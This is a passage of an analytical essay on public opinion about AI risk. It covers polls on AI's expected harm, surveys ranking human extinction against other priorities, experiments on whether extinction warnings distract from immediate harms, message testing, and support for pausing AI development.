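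Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in less than a year. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 53% in September, so the summer's incidents and warnings don't seem to have raised the figure.

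People ranked AI low among public problems. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which draws on that survey, people considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. That ranking may have changed since the summer of 2026.

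AI looks far more important to voters when a question mentions no other issue. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. The poll doesn't show how many of them would still choose that candidate if they disagreed with her about taxes or healthcare.

### Preventing extinction compared with other aims

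*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2022 survey of 185 Americans, in which 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from any cause should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median respondent thought that the world spent 2% of its income on reducing this risk and should spend 11%.

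In March 2024 they asked another 251 Americans to rank eight aims from most to least important.

| Aim | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transport | 5.86 |
| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.67 |

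People disagreed a lot about where to rank extinction, which its average rank doesn't show. The standard deviation of the ranks, a measure of their spread, was 2.73. Random ranking would have given about 2.3, so people tended to put extinction near the top or near the bottom.

An earlier survey of 183 Americans shows how much the priority people give to preventing extinction depends on what they compare it with. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked whether reducing the risk of extinction deserved funding more than other areas of government, such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, where answers above 4 favoured preventing extinction. That single question compared extinction with the rest of government, whereas the ranking task made people place it above or below health care.

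Coleman and colleagues also asked the 2022 group how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median answer was 30%, six times the group's median estimate of how likely it was. For 71.4% of respondents, the required chance was higher than their own estimate, so by their own standard extinction wasn't likely enough to be the highest priority. But 62.7% had agreed that it should be, so at least 34% of the group gave contradictory answers.

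The researchers then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They asked how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority, but half the participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. That half gave a median of 9.5% for extinction, compared with 20% in the other half. However, when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five other aims, they gave preventing extinction no more priority than the other half did.

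Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. They also point out that some people may think relieving suffering today matters more than protecting humanity's future. That would be a moral view, and a higher estimate of the danger wouldn't necessarily change it.

### Why a high estimate may cause little worry

People may not firmly believe the number they give. In another of the team's experiments, some respondents spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences, a lesson meant to make them take unlikely disasters more seriously. But their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had no lesson. If a short lesson can lower estimates this much, they probably aren't settled beliefs, though they may still express real unease.

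The danger may also feel distant. At a constant rate, a 15% chance between 2023 and 2100 is about 0.2% a year, or roughly 1 in 470. Someone who believes that could reasonably go most weeks without thinking about it and still want governments to act.

People also expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In a Fox News poll, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States, while 21% said it helps (Balara, 2026). They were almost evenly divided about its effect on their personal lives, with 30% saying it hurts and 26% saying it helps. A person who fears human extinction can't consistently expect to be spared, but may still think of AI as a problem for the country more than for themselves.

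Feeling powerless may keep some people from worrying. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, told the Associated Press that he had no way to control AI. But 92.4% of Coleman and colleagues' respondents said humanity as a whole could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. On average, they rated governments' ability to reduce it meaningfully at 5.78 out of 7, companies' at 4.87 and ordinary citizens' at 3.04. Someone with these views could want the government to act while seeing little reason to dwell on the danger herself. To test this explanation, a pollster would have to check whether people who feel powerless worry less.

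### Whether one danger crowds out another

Another explanation is that people are too occupied with jobs, bills and family to worry much about extinction. Critics of extinction warnings fear that the warnings instead distract people from harms AI already causes, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments on Prolific. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so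 that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In some experiments they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

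| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
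| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven fell, the May rating of their impact, and the drop narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger June experiment, where people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

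This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss AI's other harms, at least in the short term. But the participants could raise every rating at once, while a legislature with limited time for AI has to choose which harms to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention.

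The result also doesn't show whether everyday worries reduce fear of extinction. Testing that would require comparing how people rated existential risks after reading about immediate harms with the control group's ratings, but in the paper Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of the existential headlines.

### Messages about extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children because warnings of extinction don't move people to act. Its main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans that October, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person completed fifteen rounds, choosing the most and least compelling of four random messages in each. The aim was to find out which messages would get people to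 take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The paper offers three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. It notes that these are inferences from research on other subjects, with no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Avoidance of death seems the weakest reason, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, even though they presumably also make people think about dying.

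The test only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message could still persuade many people. Respondents also only said what would move them, without having to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so the theme that ranked first might not mobilise many people.

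Google searches give the argument some support. Interest in "AI extinction" peaked when the CAIS statement came out, but that peak was far below interest in "AI suicide" after news reports in 2025 about a teenager who killed himself. According to the paper, search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting action. The data also end a year before the warnings of September 2026, which received much more coverage.

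### Support for a pause or a slowdown

In Politico's September 2026 poll, as reported by The Blaze, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but only 48% favoured pausing its development. Another 31% wanted development to continue, and 22% didn't know. At least 15% of adults therefore saw such a risk and didn't favour a pause.

These totals can't show whether people who see a risk are more likely to want a pause. Anywhere from 11% to 48% of adults could both see at least a moderate risk and want a pause. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 30%. The split by vote hints at a connection, since Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters both to see at least a moderate risk and to favour a pause (58% to 44%). But loyalty to a president who opposes a slowdown could explain the difference in support for a pause, whatever voters think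 of the danger.

In a Quinnipiac poll with four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of adults wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 38% were very concerned about a threat to human survival, so at least 8% of adults were very concerned but chose a milder option than stopping, or none.

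People can also support strict rules without fearing extinction. In that poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. Since 25% were unconcerned about human survival, at least 11% of respondents must have been unconcerned and still wanted the standards.

People also wanted to slow AI down before the recent alarm. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in August 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI's development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had found that most adults hardly worried about AI in their daily lives. If both polls described the same public, at least 40% of people wanted a slowdown but worried little or not at all.

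The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly did not clearly rise over the summer of 2026 either. It was 63% in February, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64% in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The comparison is rough because different organisations ran the polls, and 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure".

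A table of support for a pause by perceived risk (high, moderate or negligible) would show directly how far the two go together. Pollsters usually break their results down by demographics and politics instead. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), for example, sorts the answers of 1,007 likely voters by gender, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote. The Blaze's account of the Politico poll gives only the split by vote.

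CBS News (2026) found in its March poll of 2,500 adults that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want the government to restrict its use. Politico and Quinnipiac each asked their respondents about both the danger and policy, so they could check whether belief in a chance of extinction has a similar link to policy views without running another poll.
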